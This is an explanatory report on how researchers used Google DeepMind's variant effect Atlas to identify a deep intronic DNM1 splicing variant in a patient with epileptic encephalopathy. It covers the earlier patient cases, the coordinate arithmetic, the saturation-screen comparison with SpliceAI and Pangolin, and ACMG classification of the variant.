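The prefix "p." indicates a change to the protein, and the brackets mean that the change is predicted. The last entry means that 15 amino acids are inserted between isoleucine 398 and arginine 399. When one amino acid replaces another, the name gives the old amino acid, its position and the new one. For example, p.Arg237Trp, the most common DNM1 disease variant in von Spiczak and colleagues' patients, replaces arginine 237 with tryptophan.

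A laboratory can miss a variant if it uses the wrong message. LOVD's *Variant #0000904730* (2022), an entry in a public variant database, lists c.1197-8G>A under both names. It gives the two added amino acids for the 10a message but "p.(=)", meaning no predicted change to the protein, for the 10b message. A laboratory that checks introns up to 20 letters from an exon would examine this variant if its software used the 10a message, but could miss it with the 10b message. The second variant would be outside that limit with either message.

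Some databases avoid the problem by labelling each variant with its position on the chromosome. GeneBe's *9-128225994-G-A* describes a G-to-A change at letter 128,225,994 of chromosome 9. This is the variant found with the Atlas, and it is five letters from the one Harms and colleagues reported.

### Eight people with c.1197-8G>A

In *DNM1-Related Disorders* (2021), Ruggiero, Lusk and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia described three patients with c.1197-8G>A, who came from the hospital's own patient group and referrals from elsewhere. All three had infantile spasms, severe developmental delay and weak muscle tone, like other patients with DNM1 encephalopathy. The researchers couldn't explain how a splicing variant would have the same effect as the known variants. Splicing errors often ruin a gene's messenger RNA, but losing one copy of DNM1 doesn't cause the disease.

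The following year, Parthasarathy and colleagues reported eight people with the variant, all with typical DNM1 encephalopathy. It was *de novo* in these patients. Each person has about 75 new variants out of 9 billion possible SNVs, so any particular one arises on average in roughly one person in 120 million. Some changes happen much more often than that average, and the researchers were looking for such patients, but eight cases are still unlikely to be a coincidence.

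To find out what the variant does, the researchers used a minigene, a small artificial gene that contains the stretch of DNA under study. They put it into cultured cells and examined how the cells spliced its RNA. The variant had created a new AG at the eighth and seventh letters before exon 10a, and the cells treated it as the end of the intron. The last six letters of the intron therefore stayed in the message:

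```
usual 10a message     exon 9 | exon 10a
with c.1197-8G>A      exon 9 | last 6 letters of intron | exon 10a
with c.1197-46C>G     exon 9 | last 45 letters of intron | exon 10a
```

Six letters form two triplets, so the cell can make an almost normal protein with two extra amino acids. This resolves the puzzle from 2021, because a nearly complete protein can still interfere with its normal partners.

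The evidence for that interference is less direct than the evidence for the splicing error. Parthasarathy and colleagues modelled the structure of the altered protein and predicted that the extra amino acids would impair the work it does in groups. In tissue from one patient who had died, they also found enlarged vesicles built up against the cell membrane, as expected if dynamin-1 were failing to cut them free. The minigene result comes from cultured cells splicing an artificial gene, so it doesn't show how much of the faulty message a patient's brain makes.

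The study included three other people, whose variants each replaced one amino acid in exon 10a or 10b. *De novo Variants Affecting DNM1 Exon 10a Cause Severe Developmental and Epileptic Encephalopathy* (Parthasarathy, Ruggiero and colleagues, 2022), the conference abstract for the same work, reports severe disease in both people with exon 10a variants. The girl with the exon 10b variant had much milder symptoms, with no epilepsy and the ability to speak in short sentences at age four. This fits the RNA results, although one patient isn't enough to establish that exon 10b variants are generally milder.

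### One boy with c.1197-46C>G

Harms and colleagues, at the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf, described a boy who had his first long seizure at six weeks of age. He later had more than 100 seizures a day. Ten drugs and vitamins, steroids and a special diet brought little lasting improvement. At two, he still had more than 50 seizures a day, could not hold up his head, and did not respond to sights or sounds.

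The researchers sequenced the exomes of the boy and his healthy parents. They kept rare variants in introns as well as exons and found three *de novo* variants. One was c.1197-46C>G in DNM1, which was close enough to exon 10a for exome sequencing to detect it.

The variant was absent from gnomAD, the catalogue of population variants that supplied AVI's training data. One person in the catalogue had a different change at the same position, from C to T, which would not create an AG. Four splicing programs predicted that the boy's variant would create a new intron end.

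Harms and colleagues then tested RNA from the skin cells of the boy and three healthy people. They used RT-PCR, which converts RNA into DNA and makes many copies of the stretch between two chosen points. They first chose points in exons 9 and 11, on either side of the alternative exons. Every sample gave a single product of 219 letters, with no sign of an error. Skin cells mostly make the 10b message, which the variant doesn't affect.

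They repeated the test with the second point inside exon 10a, so it would copy only 10a messages. The healthy people had one product, 168 letters long. The boy had the same product and a longer one of 213 letters. Sequencing showed that the extra 45 letters were the end of the intron, as expected if the cell had cut at the new AG.

This is more direct evidence of a splicing error than a minigene test would provide, because the RNA came from the boy himself. However, the test was not designed to measure how much of his 10a message was faulty, and the sample did not come from his brain. Harms and colleagues assumed that his cells make normal and faulty 10a protein in equal amounts.

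The 45 extra letters should add 15 amino acids between amino acids 398 and 399 of dynamin-1, immediately before the part that exon 10a encodes. Harms and colleagues did not test the longer protein, but they inferred that it probably has a dominant-negative effect because earlier experiments had shown that changing amino acid 397 or 399 disrupts the assembly of dynamin-1.

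## What did the collaborators investigate, and what did the Atlas identify?

The Broad researchers searched a set of unsolved cases and found a variant close to the one Harms and colleagues had found in the boy in Hamburg.

### A second look at unsolved cases

Kahn (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind publishes AI-powered predictions for the effect of all 9 billion* that Google DeepMind let several groups of scientists try the Atlas before its release. Covill, O'Donnell-Luria and their colleagues were among them, and worked with the GREGoR Consortium on what Kahn calls "several unsolved cases". Google DeepMind lists both women as contributors to the Atlas, so their work on these cases was not an outside test of it.

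Covill described the method in a comment that appears in Chinese in *一口气算完90亿种DNA变化，谷歌用AI破解罕见病* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. The researchers used the AVI scores to decide which of a patient's millions of variants to examine first. They then opened particular variants in the Atlas to see a visual display of the predicted effects. Covill considers the combination both broad and precise, and a powerful way to find new candidates in rare disease.

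The first step can't have relied on the score alone. GeneBe gives the DNM1 variant an AVI score of 25. By the formula for the score, 10^(−2.5) of all SNVs rank that high or higher, which is 0.32%, or about one in 316. If a person's variants were spread evenly across all possible SNVs, the number scoring at least 25 would depend on how many variants the researchers ranked:

| Variants ranked | Expected number with a score of 25 or more |
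|---|---:|
| 5 million, roughly a whole genome | 16,000 |
| 1,000, an invented figure for a list already filtered by rarity and gene | 3 |
| 75, the new variants that neither parent has | 0.24 |

The first figure is too high, because most variants in a genome are common and AVI learned to give common variants low scores. But even if the true number were a tenth as large, about 1,600 other variants would score as high as the DNM1 variant or higher. In a list of a thousand rare variants in epilepsy genes, the DNM1 variant would be near the top.

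The researchers therefore probably combined the score with the usual filters for rarity, inheritance and relevant genes. Google DeepMind describes the task as finding a few causal variants among "thousands of candidates", which also suggests that some filtering came first. Neither Google DeepMind nor Kahn lists the filters or says where the variant ranked among the patient's variants.

Covill's mention of millions of variants suggests that the patient's whole genome had been read, since an exome yields only tens of thousands.

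### Finding the variant on the map

Kahn reports that the patient had epileptic encephalopathy and that the Atlas pointed to a variant in DNM1. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site in a form of the gene found only in the brain, making the resulting protein 13 amino acids longer than usual. Kahn doesn't give the variant's position. Switzerland Omics gives one from the preprint, chr9:128225994 G>A, but uses it to explain how the Atlas works, without linking it to a patient. Counting DNA letters shows that the two accounts are consistent.

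The number 128,225,994 is a position on chromosome 9 in hg38, the current standard version of the reference genome. (In the older version, hg19, the same letter is number 130,988,273.) LOVD places the variant that Parthasarathy and colleagues studied, c.1197-8G>A, at position 128,226,027 in hg38. That variant is eight letters before exon 10a, so the exon must begin at 128,226,035. The rest is subtraction:

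```
start of exon 10a          128,226,035
position of the variant    128,225,994
difference                          41
```

The variant is therefore c.1197-41G>A in the 10a message, which is the name GeneBe lists, and c.1335+1605G>A in the 10b message. The same counting works for the Hamburg boy's variant. LOVD's *Variant #0000908423* puts that variant at 128,225,989, which is 46 letters before the exon, as its name requires.

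A change from G to A at the 41st letter before the exon creates an AG if the next letter is a G. If the cell treats this AG as the end of the intron, it cuts just after the AG and keeps the 39 letters between the cut and the exon. Those letters make 13 triplets, which matches the 13 amino acids that Kahn reports.

| Variant | Position (hg38) | Letters before exon 10a | New AG, counted back from the exon | Letters kept | Amino acids added |
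|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| C>G, Hamburg boy | 128,225,989 | 46 | 47 and 46 | 45 | 15 |
| G>A, found with the Atlas | 128,225,994 | 41 | 41 and 40 | 39 | 13 |
| G>A, eight earlier patients | 128,226,027 | 8 | 8 and 7 | 6 | 2 |

GeneBe also lists a matching prediction from Pangolin, an older splicing predictor, which places the new boundary two letters after the variant. The variant is at the 41st letter and the numbering counts down, so this is the 39th letter, the first that the cell would keep.

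### Thirteen more amino acids

Because 39 is a multiple of three, the cell still reads everything after the extra letters in the usual triplets. The extra letters don't start a triplet of their own, however. Exon 10a begins with letter 1197 of the coding message, and 1197 is 3 × 399, so the exon's first letter is the third letter of triplet 399. The other two letters of that triplet are at the end of exon 9. The extra letters separate them:

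```
usual message     [2 from exon 9 + 1 from exon 10a]        1 triplet

faulty message    [2 from exon 9 + 1 extra]                1 triplet
                  [36 extra]                              12 triplets
                  [2 extra + 1 from exon 10a]              1 triplet

total  14 triplets
```

One triplet has become fourteen, a gain of thirteen.

The extra letters could still have ruined the protein if they contained a stop signal, one of the three triplets that tell the cell to end the protein, but the earlier case makes that unlikely. The Hamburg boy's faulty message keeps 45 letters of the same intron, and the last 39 match these extra letters. The six letters before them make exactly two triplets, so the cell reads the shared letters in the same groups of three. Harms and colleagues predicted that the boy's message would add 15 amino acids and contain no stop signal in the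 extra letters.

By the same reasoning, at least 12 of the 13 amino acids in the new case should be identical to the last 12 of the boy's 15 and sit at the same place in dynamin-1's middle domain. If the prediction is right, the two patients make almost the same abnormal protein, which is a better reason to suspect the variant than its AVI score. The earlier work on DNM1 had linked such a protein to severe epilepsy.

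The coordinates and the earlier papers show what the protein would look like if cells used the new AG, but laboratory experiments are needed to establish whether cells use it.

### What the score was made of

Splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's AVI score, according to Kahn, who doesn't break down the other 31%. The protein inputs should have added little because the variant is intronic, so the rest probably came from AlphaGenome's other predictions and from conservation. Google DeepMind has released the attributions for every SNV as a 283.9-gigabyte file, where readers can look up the full breakdown.

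Other general-purpose scores gave little indication that the variant was harmful. GeneBe lists a CADD score of 14 for it. CADD uses the same kind of scale as AVI, so this score puts the variant in the top 4% of SNVs. In the invented list of a thousand candidates, about 40 would score that high by chance, compared with three for the variant's AVI score. GeneBe marks the results from CADD and two similar programs, DANN and BayesDel, as benign.

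One likely reason is that the position is poorly conserved. Conservation is good at detecting damage to a letter that already had an important function, but it doesn't show how harmful a particular new letter would be where the original hardly mattered. Here the original G may have had no function, and the harm would come from the AG that the new letter creates.

Pangolin, however, gave the variant 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, a strong prediction of a new splice site. Anyone who had run Pangolin on this part of the intron could have found the variant without the Atlas. AVI's advantage was that the researchers didn't need a separate splicing analysis to notice the variant.

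GeneBe's automated classification shows how software can miss such a signal. The site scores the variant with a points system based on the clinical criteria that specialists use. It adds two points because the variant is absent from gnomAD and subtracts four because the computational evidence looks benign, for a total of −2, or "likely benign". In explaining the subtraction, the site notes that no splicing data were available, although the Pangolin score appears further down the same page. The site also based its classification on the 10b message, in which the variant is 1,605 letters from the nearest preceding exon boundary.

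### Why the patient's blood gave no answer

Kahn reports that earlier RNA sequencing of the patient's blood was inconclusive because blood cells hardly use the affected part of the gene.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that RNA sequencing of a blood sample picks up 20 fragments that cross the end of exon 9, and that one DNM1 message in 50 contains exon 10a. On average, 0.4 of those fragments would come from 10a messages, and only about half of that, 0.2, would come from the copy of the gene with the variant. About four times in five, the test would detect no 10a fragments from that copy, and the patient's RNA would look normal.

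Twenty fragments from the brain's cortex would be far more informative. Parthasarathy and colleagues measured a ratio of 5.7 to 1 there, so about 17 of the 20 would come from 10a messages, and eight or nine of those would come from the affected copy. But doctors can't take a brain sample from a living child just to check a variant.

AlphaGenome needs only the DNA sequence. That was probably what made the Atlas most useful in this case, since the patient's RNA couldn't settle the question.

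Kahn's description of the 10a form as "found only in the brain" is a little too strong, because Harms and colleagues also detected it in skin cells.

### Earlier reports of the variant

Google DeepMind says that Covill and her colleagues found a variant that previous research had overlooked. GeneBe lists no publications about the variant, but it shows two submissions to ClinVar from different organisations. Both classify the variant as of uncertain significance for developmental and epileptic encephalopathy 31A, the catalogue name for the dominant form of the DNM1 disorder.

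GeneBe doesn't show when the submissions arrived or which patients they describe. If one of them concerns the Broad patient, "overlooked" would mean that a laboratory saw the variant but couldn't decide what it did, and the Atlas would have helped to explain a variant already on record. Kahn's report that the researchers *reclassified* the variant as likely pathogenic fits this reading, because it implies that the variant already had a classification. Google DeepMind's statement in a shorter post that the prediction provided "crucial supporting evidence to successfully solve the case" also fits.

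The submissions might instead describe other people with the same disorder. That would matter more medically, because finding the same extremely rare variant in several unrelated patients would be evidence that it causes their disease. It is also possible that two laboratories tested the same person and each submitted a report. Which of these happened affects how much of the discovery can be credited to the Atlas and how strong the evidence is that the variant causes disease.

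### Details missing from the public accounts

Google DeepMind's two posts and Kahn's article give the number of cases the researchers searched only as "several". The number matters because deep intronic variants explain few cases. At the 1.4% rate that Pitsava and colleagues found, there would be a 13% chance of at least one such case among ten, and a 94% chance among 200. A single success would therefore be impressive or lucky in a search of ten cases, but slightly disappointing in a search of 200. The Broad researchers' cases may have been through different tests, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

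The accounts also don't report how many other variants in this patient scored 25 or more, or how the researchers ruled them out. They don't mention whether the search found promising variants in other patients that later failed in the laboratory. Without this information, a reader can't tell how much laboratory work each real discovery would take.

Kahn also says little about the patient, giving the diagnosis of epileptic encephalopathy but not the patient's age, sex, age at first seizure or response to treatment. A description of the symptoms would help show whether this patient fits the usual pattern of DNM1 encephalopathy.

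There is no full explanation of why earlier analysis missed the variant, apart from the inconclusive blood test. Several ordinary filters could have removed it. It is 41 letters from exon 10a, outside the 20-letter limit that the hospital in Stockholm uses for introns, and a general score such as CADD would have ranked it low. Poor sequencing is a less likely reason, because exome sequencing detected the Hamburg boy's variant, which is slightly further from the exon.

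The most important omission is that neither Google DeepMind nor Kahn mentions whether the researchers tested the patient's parents. If the variant is *de novo*, as in nearly all known patients with the dominant disorder, it would be among only about 75 such variants in the patient's genome, and the chance that at least one of them would score 25 or more by luck is about one in five. If a healthy parent has the variant in all of their cells, it is probably not the cause.

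## How was the prediction tested in the laboratory, and did it beat older tools?

The researchers tested the prediction with a saturation screen, an experiment that tries every single-letter change in a chosen stretch of DNA. Switzerland Omics reports that they altered 265 letters of DNM1, tested 796 variants in five cell lines (cells that laboratories can grow indefinitely), and measured how often the cells used alternative splice sites. According to Google DeepMind, the results confirmed the false splice site and revealed nearby variants with similar effects. AlphaGenome was very good at predicting which variants would alter splicing, but two older programs did almost exactly as well.

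Each of the 265 letters can change to any of three others, which makes 795 variants rather than 796. The extra one may be the unaltered sequence, which the researchers would have needed for comparison, but Switzerland Omics doesn't explain the number.

### Why test the neighbours?

Testing the patient's variant alone would have shown whether cells use the new AG, and the other variants help to explain the result. The original G at the patient's position can change to A, C or T, but only the change to A creates the new AG. If only that change produces the longer message, the new AG is responsible. If all three changes produce it, the original G probably had a function, and losing it causes the error.

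The stretch between the patient's variant and exon 10a also contains the position of c.1197-8G>A, the variant found in eight earlier patients. Parthasarathy and colleagues had already shown that this variant adds six letters to the message, so researchers who screen the stretch can check their results against that finding.

Developers of splicing models often run the same kind of experiment in software. *OpenSpliceAI* describes how SpliceAI's developers changed every letter around one exon of the gene U2SURP and recorded how the predicted exon boundary changed. Avsec and colleagues did the same for that exon with AlphaGenome. A laboratory screen provides measurements to compare with such predictions, letter by letter.

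The results could also help future patients, because a laboratory that finds one of the other variants could look up its effect. But a nearby variant with a similar effect on splicing may not cause the same disease. The patient's variant should add 39 letters, a multiple of three. A new AG one letter further from the exon would add 40, which would shift every later triplet and probably ruin the protein. Losing the protein from one copy of DNM1 doesn't cause the dominant disorder, so this variant might harm a patient less even though it damages the message more. If new AGs were equally likely at every distance from the exon, only about a third would add a multiple of three letters.

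### From altered DNA to a count

Neither Google DeepMind nor Switzerland Omics describes the laboratory procedure, but similar screens show how it usually works. In *Generative Design of Cell Type-Specific RNA Splicing Elements for Programmable Gene Regulation*, researchers made a library of 17,694 DNA sequences, each with one letter changed. They put the library into four cell lines, collected the RNA, and sequenced it to measure how much of each spliced form the cells made.

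Intronic variants make this harder, because the cell normally cuts out the altered letter along with the rest of the intron. That happens in the DNM1 case even when the cell uses the false site, since it cuts just after the new AG. The finished message therefore contains no trace of the variant, and with hundreds of variants in one mixture, nobody could match a message to the DNA it came from. A common solution is to add a barcode, a short artificial sequence that identifies the variant, to a part of the message that the cell keeps:

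```
artificial gene     first exon ---- altered intron ---- exon 10a + barcode

true end used       first exon | exon 10a + barcode
false end used      first exon | 39 extra letters | exon 10a + barcode
```

The researchers can then group the messages by barcode and count how many have the extra letters. Here are some invented counts for three sequences:

| Sequence | Cut at the true intron end | Cut elsewhere | Alternative site usage |
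|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| Patient's position, G to A | 380 | 620 | 62% |
| Patient's position, G to C | 975 | 25 | 2.5% |

The researchers have to decide how large a change in the counts must be for a variant to be listed as altering splicing. If they required a rise of at least ten percentage points over the unaltered sequence, only the change to A would count here. Google DeepMind and Switzerland Omics don't give the threshold for the DNM1 screen, name the five cell lines, or report how often the cells used the false site in the patient's version. GeneBe found no result for the variant in MaveDB, a public repository for experiments of this kind.

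Another approach is to edit the DNA in the cells' own chromosomes. The cells then splice the natural gene, with its full introns, but the method works only if they make enough of the right messenger RNA. Cells that rarely use exon 10a would provide little evidence, which was also the problem with the patient's blood. Switzerland Omics lists the DNM1 experiment separately from "saturation genome editing", so the researchers probably used artificial genes.

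### How SpliceAI and Pangolin work

SpliceAI is a 32-layer neural network that estimates how likely each letter is to be the start of an intron (a donor site) or the end of one (an acceptor site). According to *Splicing defects in rare diseases*, its developers built it partly to find variants that activate cryptic splice sites, which laboratories and earlier programs often missed.

Like AlphaGenome, SpliceAI scores a variant by comparing its predictions with and without the change. It reports four scores, one each for acceptor gain, acceptor loss, donor gain and donor loss. *Combining full-length gene assay and SpliceAI to interpret the splicing impact* plots all four for every possible coding SNV in another gene, SPINK1.

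Pangolin predicts how often cells use a splice site. It makes separate predictions for different tissues, and a researcher can average the changes across tissues. To test it, *Predicting RNA splicing from DNA sequence using Pangolin* used blood RNA from 922 people. The researchers identified common variants associated with splicing differences, then checked whether Pangolin could distinguish the most likely cause of each difference from other nearby variants.

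Avsec and colleagues argue that the older programs are limited because they leave out splice junctions, which AlphaGenome predicts, or competition between splice sites. Competition matters in DNM1 because the false intron end is only 39 letters from the true one, and a cell can use either.

AlphaGenome's million-letter input probably gives it little advantage here. The start of exon 10a is 41 letters from the patient's variant and the end of exon 10b is 1,605 letters away, so both are well within SpliceAI's input of roughly 10,000 letters.

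### What AUPRC measures

The researchers compared the programs using AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Suppose a program ranks ten variants from most to least likely to alter splicing, and the laboratory finds that three of them really do. Someone working down the list can calculate two numbers at each step:

- **Precision:** the share of the variants checked so far that are real.
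- **Recall:** the share of all the real variants found so far.

The curve plots precision against recall. A common way to estimate the area under it is to take the precision each time a real variant turns up and average the results:

| Program | Ranks of the three real variants | Precision at each | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---:|
| A | 1, 2, 5 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.60 | 0.87 |
| B | 1, 3, 4 | 1.00, 0.67, 0.75 | 0.81 |

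A perfect program would rank the real variants first, second and third, for an AUPRC of 1. In a long list, random ranking gives an AUPRC close to the share of variants that are real, so it would give about 0.1 if a tenth of the variants in a screen altered splicing. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a program that called every variant harmless would be right 90% of the time.

AUPRC depends only on how a program ranks the variants. A program could predict that cells use a false site 5% of the time when the real figure is 60% and still get a perfect AUPRC, as long as it ranked every variant that alters splicing above every variant that doesn't. The DNM1 result therefore shows that AlphaGenome can pick out the variants that alter splicing, but not that it can predict how much faulty message a cell will make.

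### A difference of 0.003

Switzerland Omics gives these results for the DNM1 screen:

| Score | AUPRC |
|---|---:|
| AlphaGenome's merged splicing score | 0.943 |
| Splicing attribution in AVI | 0.943 |
| SpliceAI | 0.940 |
| Pangolin | 0.939 |

AlphaGenome did well on a test that was demanding because it directly measured what the model predicts. The released version was trained on measurements across the whole reference genome, which would include any measurements of normal DNM1 splicing. It was not trained on measurements of the altered sequences, so the screen is still a fair test of its predictions for variants.

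The lead of 0.003 in AUPRC over SpliceAI is too small to mean much, because one misplaced variant could produce it. Suppose 80 of the 796 variants altered splicing. A program that ranked those 80 first would have an AUPRC of 1. If the last of them fell from 80th place to 105th, the AUPRC would drop to (79 + 80/105)/80, or 0.997.

The AUPRC of 0.943 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.87 to 0.98, using a standard approximation with 80 real variants. Comparing the programs directly would be more precise because they all scored the same variants, but Switzerland Omics doesn't report such a comparison.

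Measurement error could also affect the order. In the screen of 17,694 sequences, the researchers measured the same unaltered sequences in two experiments, and the results correlated at 0.919. Despite this good agreement, a variant close to the threshold could still count as real in one experiment and harmless in the other.

Training also affects a program's predictions. *OpenSpliceAI* compared SpliceAI with a retrained version of the same design by changing the DNA letters around 200 splice sites in software. The median correlation between their predictions was 0.857. If retraining can change a program's predictions that much, a gap of 0.003 between two programs is weak evidence of which has the better design.

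AVI's splicing attribution is based on AlphaGenome's splicing predictions, so its identical result isn't a second confirmation. The researchers found the patient's variant using the full AVI score, which combines splicing with conservation and other evidence. The 0.943 is for splicing alone, so it doesn't measure how well their search method works.

All four scores did so well that this stretch of DNA may be too easy a test to show which is best. In random sequence, about one in eight single-letter changes creates a new AG, and a simple text search can find them all. It would be useful to know how much better the neural networks did than a basic program that looks for new AGs and checks the few letters around them.

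### Would an older program have found the variant?

Pangolin, an older tool, would probably have flagged the patient's variant too. It gave the variant a score of 0.77, and *Integrating single-cell sQTL mapping with deep-learning splicing prediction identifies causal variants* treats a score above 0.2 from either Pangolin or SpliceAI as a sign that a variant may alter splicing.

GeneBe doesn't list a SpliceAI score for the variant, but it links to a Broad Institute website where anyone can calculate one. SpliceAI's strong performance across the screen (AUPRC 0.940) suggests that it would flag the variant, although it can still get individual variants wrong. All four splicing programs that Harms and colleagues ran on the Hamburg boy's variant, five letters away, succeeded, which is indirect evidence that SpliceAI would flag this one.

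SpliceAI's usual settings shouldn't have hidden the variant. The false boundary is two letters from the variant, within the 50-letter limit of the ready-made tables. *Integrated map of somatic mosaicism across human tissues in 25 individuals* instead describes the tables as covering variants up to 50 letters from an existing splice site. The patient's variant is 41 letters from exon 10a, so it meets that condition too, provided the tables list exon 10a as an exon. The same paper uses a cut-off of 0.2, which SpliceAI's developers recommend for catching as many real effects as possible, though it also produces more false alarms.

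The DNM1 variant is a fairly easy case for the older programs because it lengthens an existing exon, which takes only one new boundary. The pseudoexons that Pitsava and colleagues found were harder to detect because each needs two boundaries, which can be hundreds of letters apart. The DNM1 variant is therefore a poor test of whether AlphaGenome can find splicing errors that the older programs miss.

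If the older tools could have found the variant, the Atlas must have helped in some other way, most plausibly through its ranking. A laboratory that uses SpliceAI has to decide how a score of, say, 0.6 compares with a damaging change to a protein elsewhere in the genome, whereas AVI puts both on one scale. Covill's account in 第一财经 of the search fits this explanation.

The disadvantage of a single scale is that it ranks variants that disrupt splicing against every other kind of damaging variant, and the DNM1 variant reached only the top 0.32% of SNVs. A list sorted by splicing alone might have placed it higher, and laboratories can also make such a list from the Atlas using AlphaGenome's merged splicing scores.

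The Atlas's predictions for the brain may also have helped. Pangolin makes predictions for separate tissues too, but researchers don't see them when they are shown only its highest score, as on GeneBe's page.

SpliceAI's users could already look up ready-made scores, so the Atlas's ease of lookup is a smaller advantage than it first appears. *Integrated map of somatic mosaicism* used downloaded SpliceAI scores but had to run AlphaGenome locally.

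If the two uncertain classifications in ClinVar mean that laboratories had already noticed the variant, the experiment would have contributed more than a better prediction program could have.

### From cell lines to a child's brain

Cell lines can splice RNA differently from nerve cells because the proteins that help choose splice sites vary between cell types. The screen of 17,694 sequences used four cell lines to study sequences whose splicing varies by cell type. One of the lines, KELLY, comes from a childhood nerve-cell cancer. Even if the DNM1 screen included a line like KELLY, a dividing cancer cell is a rough substitute for a mature neuron.

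*Splicing defects in rare diseases* points out that artificial genes usually lack full-length introns and the natural packaging of DNA, both of which can affect splicing. If the DNM1 construct contained exon 10a but not exon 10b, it also couldn't reproduce the normal choice between them. In that case, the screen could show that cells recognise the new AG, but not how much faulty message the patient's brain contains.

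The Hamburg case makes it more likely that the main result would hold in a patient. The boy's skin cells used a false intron end in the natural gene, only five or six letters from the one in the new case. But his RNA also didn't show what proportion of the message in the brain is faulty, which matters because a small amount of faulty dynamin-1 might do less harm than a large amount.

The screen measured RNA, so it provides no direct evidence about what the longer protein does. That protein might be unstable or work better than expected. Researchers could test it in cells with the uptake measurements that the 2015 experiments used for other DNM1 mutations. They could then mix it with normal dynamin-1 to see whether it interferes with the normal protein.

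## Is the variant established as the cause of the patient's disease?

The variant is probably the cause, but the public evidence is incomplete. Kahn reports that the variant is now classified as "likely pathogenic", but doesn't name the laboratory that reclassified it or list the criteria it met. By convention, "likely pathogenic" means at least 90% certainty that a variant causes disease. Whether that classification is justified here depends heavily on whether the patient's parents also have the variant.

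### How laboratories reach 90%

Laboratories classify variants with criteria that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology published in 2015. Each criterion covers one kind of evidence and has a usual strength, from supporting to very strong. The original rules listed combinations that qualified for each class. For example, one strong and one moderate piece of evidence made a variant likely pathogenic. Mayo Clinic (2026) training slides encourage laboratories to add up points instead:

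| Strength of evidence | Points | Odds of causing disease multiplied by |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 |

The odds come from a talk by Laner (2026) for the Human Genome Organisation. Evidence that a variant is harmless earns negative points. A total of 0 to 5 means uncertain significance, 6 to 9 means likely pathogenic, and 10 or more means pathogenic.

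The system conventionally starts with a 10% chance that a variant causes disease, or odds of 1 to 9. Each point multiplies the odds by 2.08, so six points multiply them by about 81:

```
starting odds        1 to 9      10%
after six points    81 to 9      90%
```

By the same arithmetic, three points give 50%, four give 68% and eight give 97%.

The 10% starting probability is reasonable for a variant that a laboratory already has some reason to suspect. It may be too high for one chosen from thousands of intronic variants, nearly all of them harmless. If the starting probability were 1%, six points would raise it to 45% and eight points to 78%. The percentages therefore help keep laboratories consistent, but nobody has measured how often variants like this one turn out to be harmful.

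Sources agree less on the cut-offs at the benign end. A variant is classified as benign starting at −4 points in Laner's slides, −6 in the Mayo Clinic's and −7 on GeneBe. The DNM1 variant's automated total of −2 is "likely benign" on all three scales.

### The version in force

Version 4.0 of the criteria, which will replace the 2015 version, is overdue. ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a planning note for a variant-interpretation program, gave 2024 as the expected release date. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues, 2026), which describes a trial of a draft in clinical laboratories, listed it as still forthcoming in March 2026. The American Society of Nephrology's *ACMG AMP Variant Classification Standards Cheat Sheet* gave late 2026 as the expected release date.

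The DNM1 classification, which became public in September, therefore almost certainly uses the 2015 criteria. National bodies add their own instructions for applying these criteria, such as the Association for Clinical Genomic Science's guide for UK laboratories (ACGS, 2024).

Version 4.0 will make the points system official and use decision trees to guide how many points each piece of evidence gets. According to ELLA, it will also divide the uncertain class into three. That would help with variants like this one, because a variant with five points and good reasons for suspicion currently has the same label as one with none.

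O'Donnell-Luria and Heidi Rehm both contributed to the Atlas and co-authored the pilot, so the collaboration included people who know the rules unusually well. But they were not independent judges of this case, because their own project was presenting it.

### An illustrative tally

The tally below is an illustration of how a laboratory might score a variant of this kind. It is not the researchers' own.

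| Evidence | Points if the variant is new in the child | Points if nobody has tested the parents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Absent from the population catalogue gnomAD | 1 | 1 |
| Present in neither parent, with parentage confirmed | 4 | 0 |
| Laboratory screen shows that the variant lengthens the protein | 2 | 2 |
| Nearly the same protein change as a known disease variant | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaGenome predicts a false splice site | 0 | 0 |
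| Symptoms fit the gene | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 4 |
| Class | Likely pathogenic | Uncertain significance |

A variant gets few points for being rare because most rare variants are harmless. GeneBe gives two points for rarity, but since 2020 ClinGen, a US programme that publishes advice on applying the criteria, has recommended giving one.

Evidence from the parents affects the total most. It usually counts for four points if tests confirm that neither parent has the variant and that both are the biological parents, but only two if parentage wasn't checked. ClinGen also advises giving less credit when many genes can cause the same symptoms, as in epilepsy. A strict laboratory might therefore award only one or two points here, for a total of five or six, which is at the border between uncertain and likely pathogenic.

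The patient's symptoms add no support under the criterion for symptoms, which is meant for a distinctive illness with a single genetic cause. Infantile spasms and delayed development are consistent with a disease-causing variant in DNM1, but also with variants in many other genes.

The new classification doesn't show whether anyone tested the parents. In the second column, two more points would be enough, and a laboratory could get them by finding the same variant in unrelated patients. The two ClinVar submissions might describe such patients.

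The point total also depends on judgement. In GeneBe's *9-128222544-G-C*, a page about another DNM1 variant, the diagnostic laboratory DASA cites "well-established" experiments showing damage but counts them only as supporting evidence, worth one point. DASA called that variant likely pathogenic, while another laboratory listed there called it pathogenic.

### One splicing error, counted once

AlphaGenome's prediction gets no points in the tally because the screen measured the effect it predicts. Under ClinGen's 2023 guidance on splicing evidence, a laboratory without RNA results can use a prediction. A SpliceAI score of 0.2 or more adds one point, and a score of 0.1 or less counts against the variant. The result of an adequate RNA experiment replaces the prediction.

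Counting both the predicted and the observed effect would count one false splice site twice as evidence. A variant with five points could then be reclassified as likely pathogenic simply because a laboratory had predicted an effect and then observed it. Adding SpliceAI's and Pangolin's predictions to AlphaGenome's would be a similar mistake, since all three estimate how the cell will splice the same RNA.

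The guidance treats experiments on the protein separately from RNA evidence. If researchers showed that the longer dynamin-1 stops cells from taking in vesicles, they could count that result in addition to the RNA evidence, because altered RNA can still produce a working protein.

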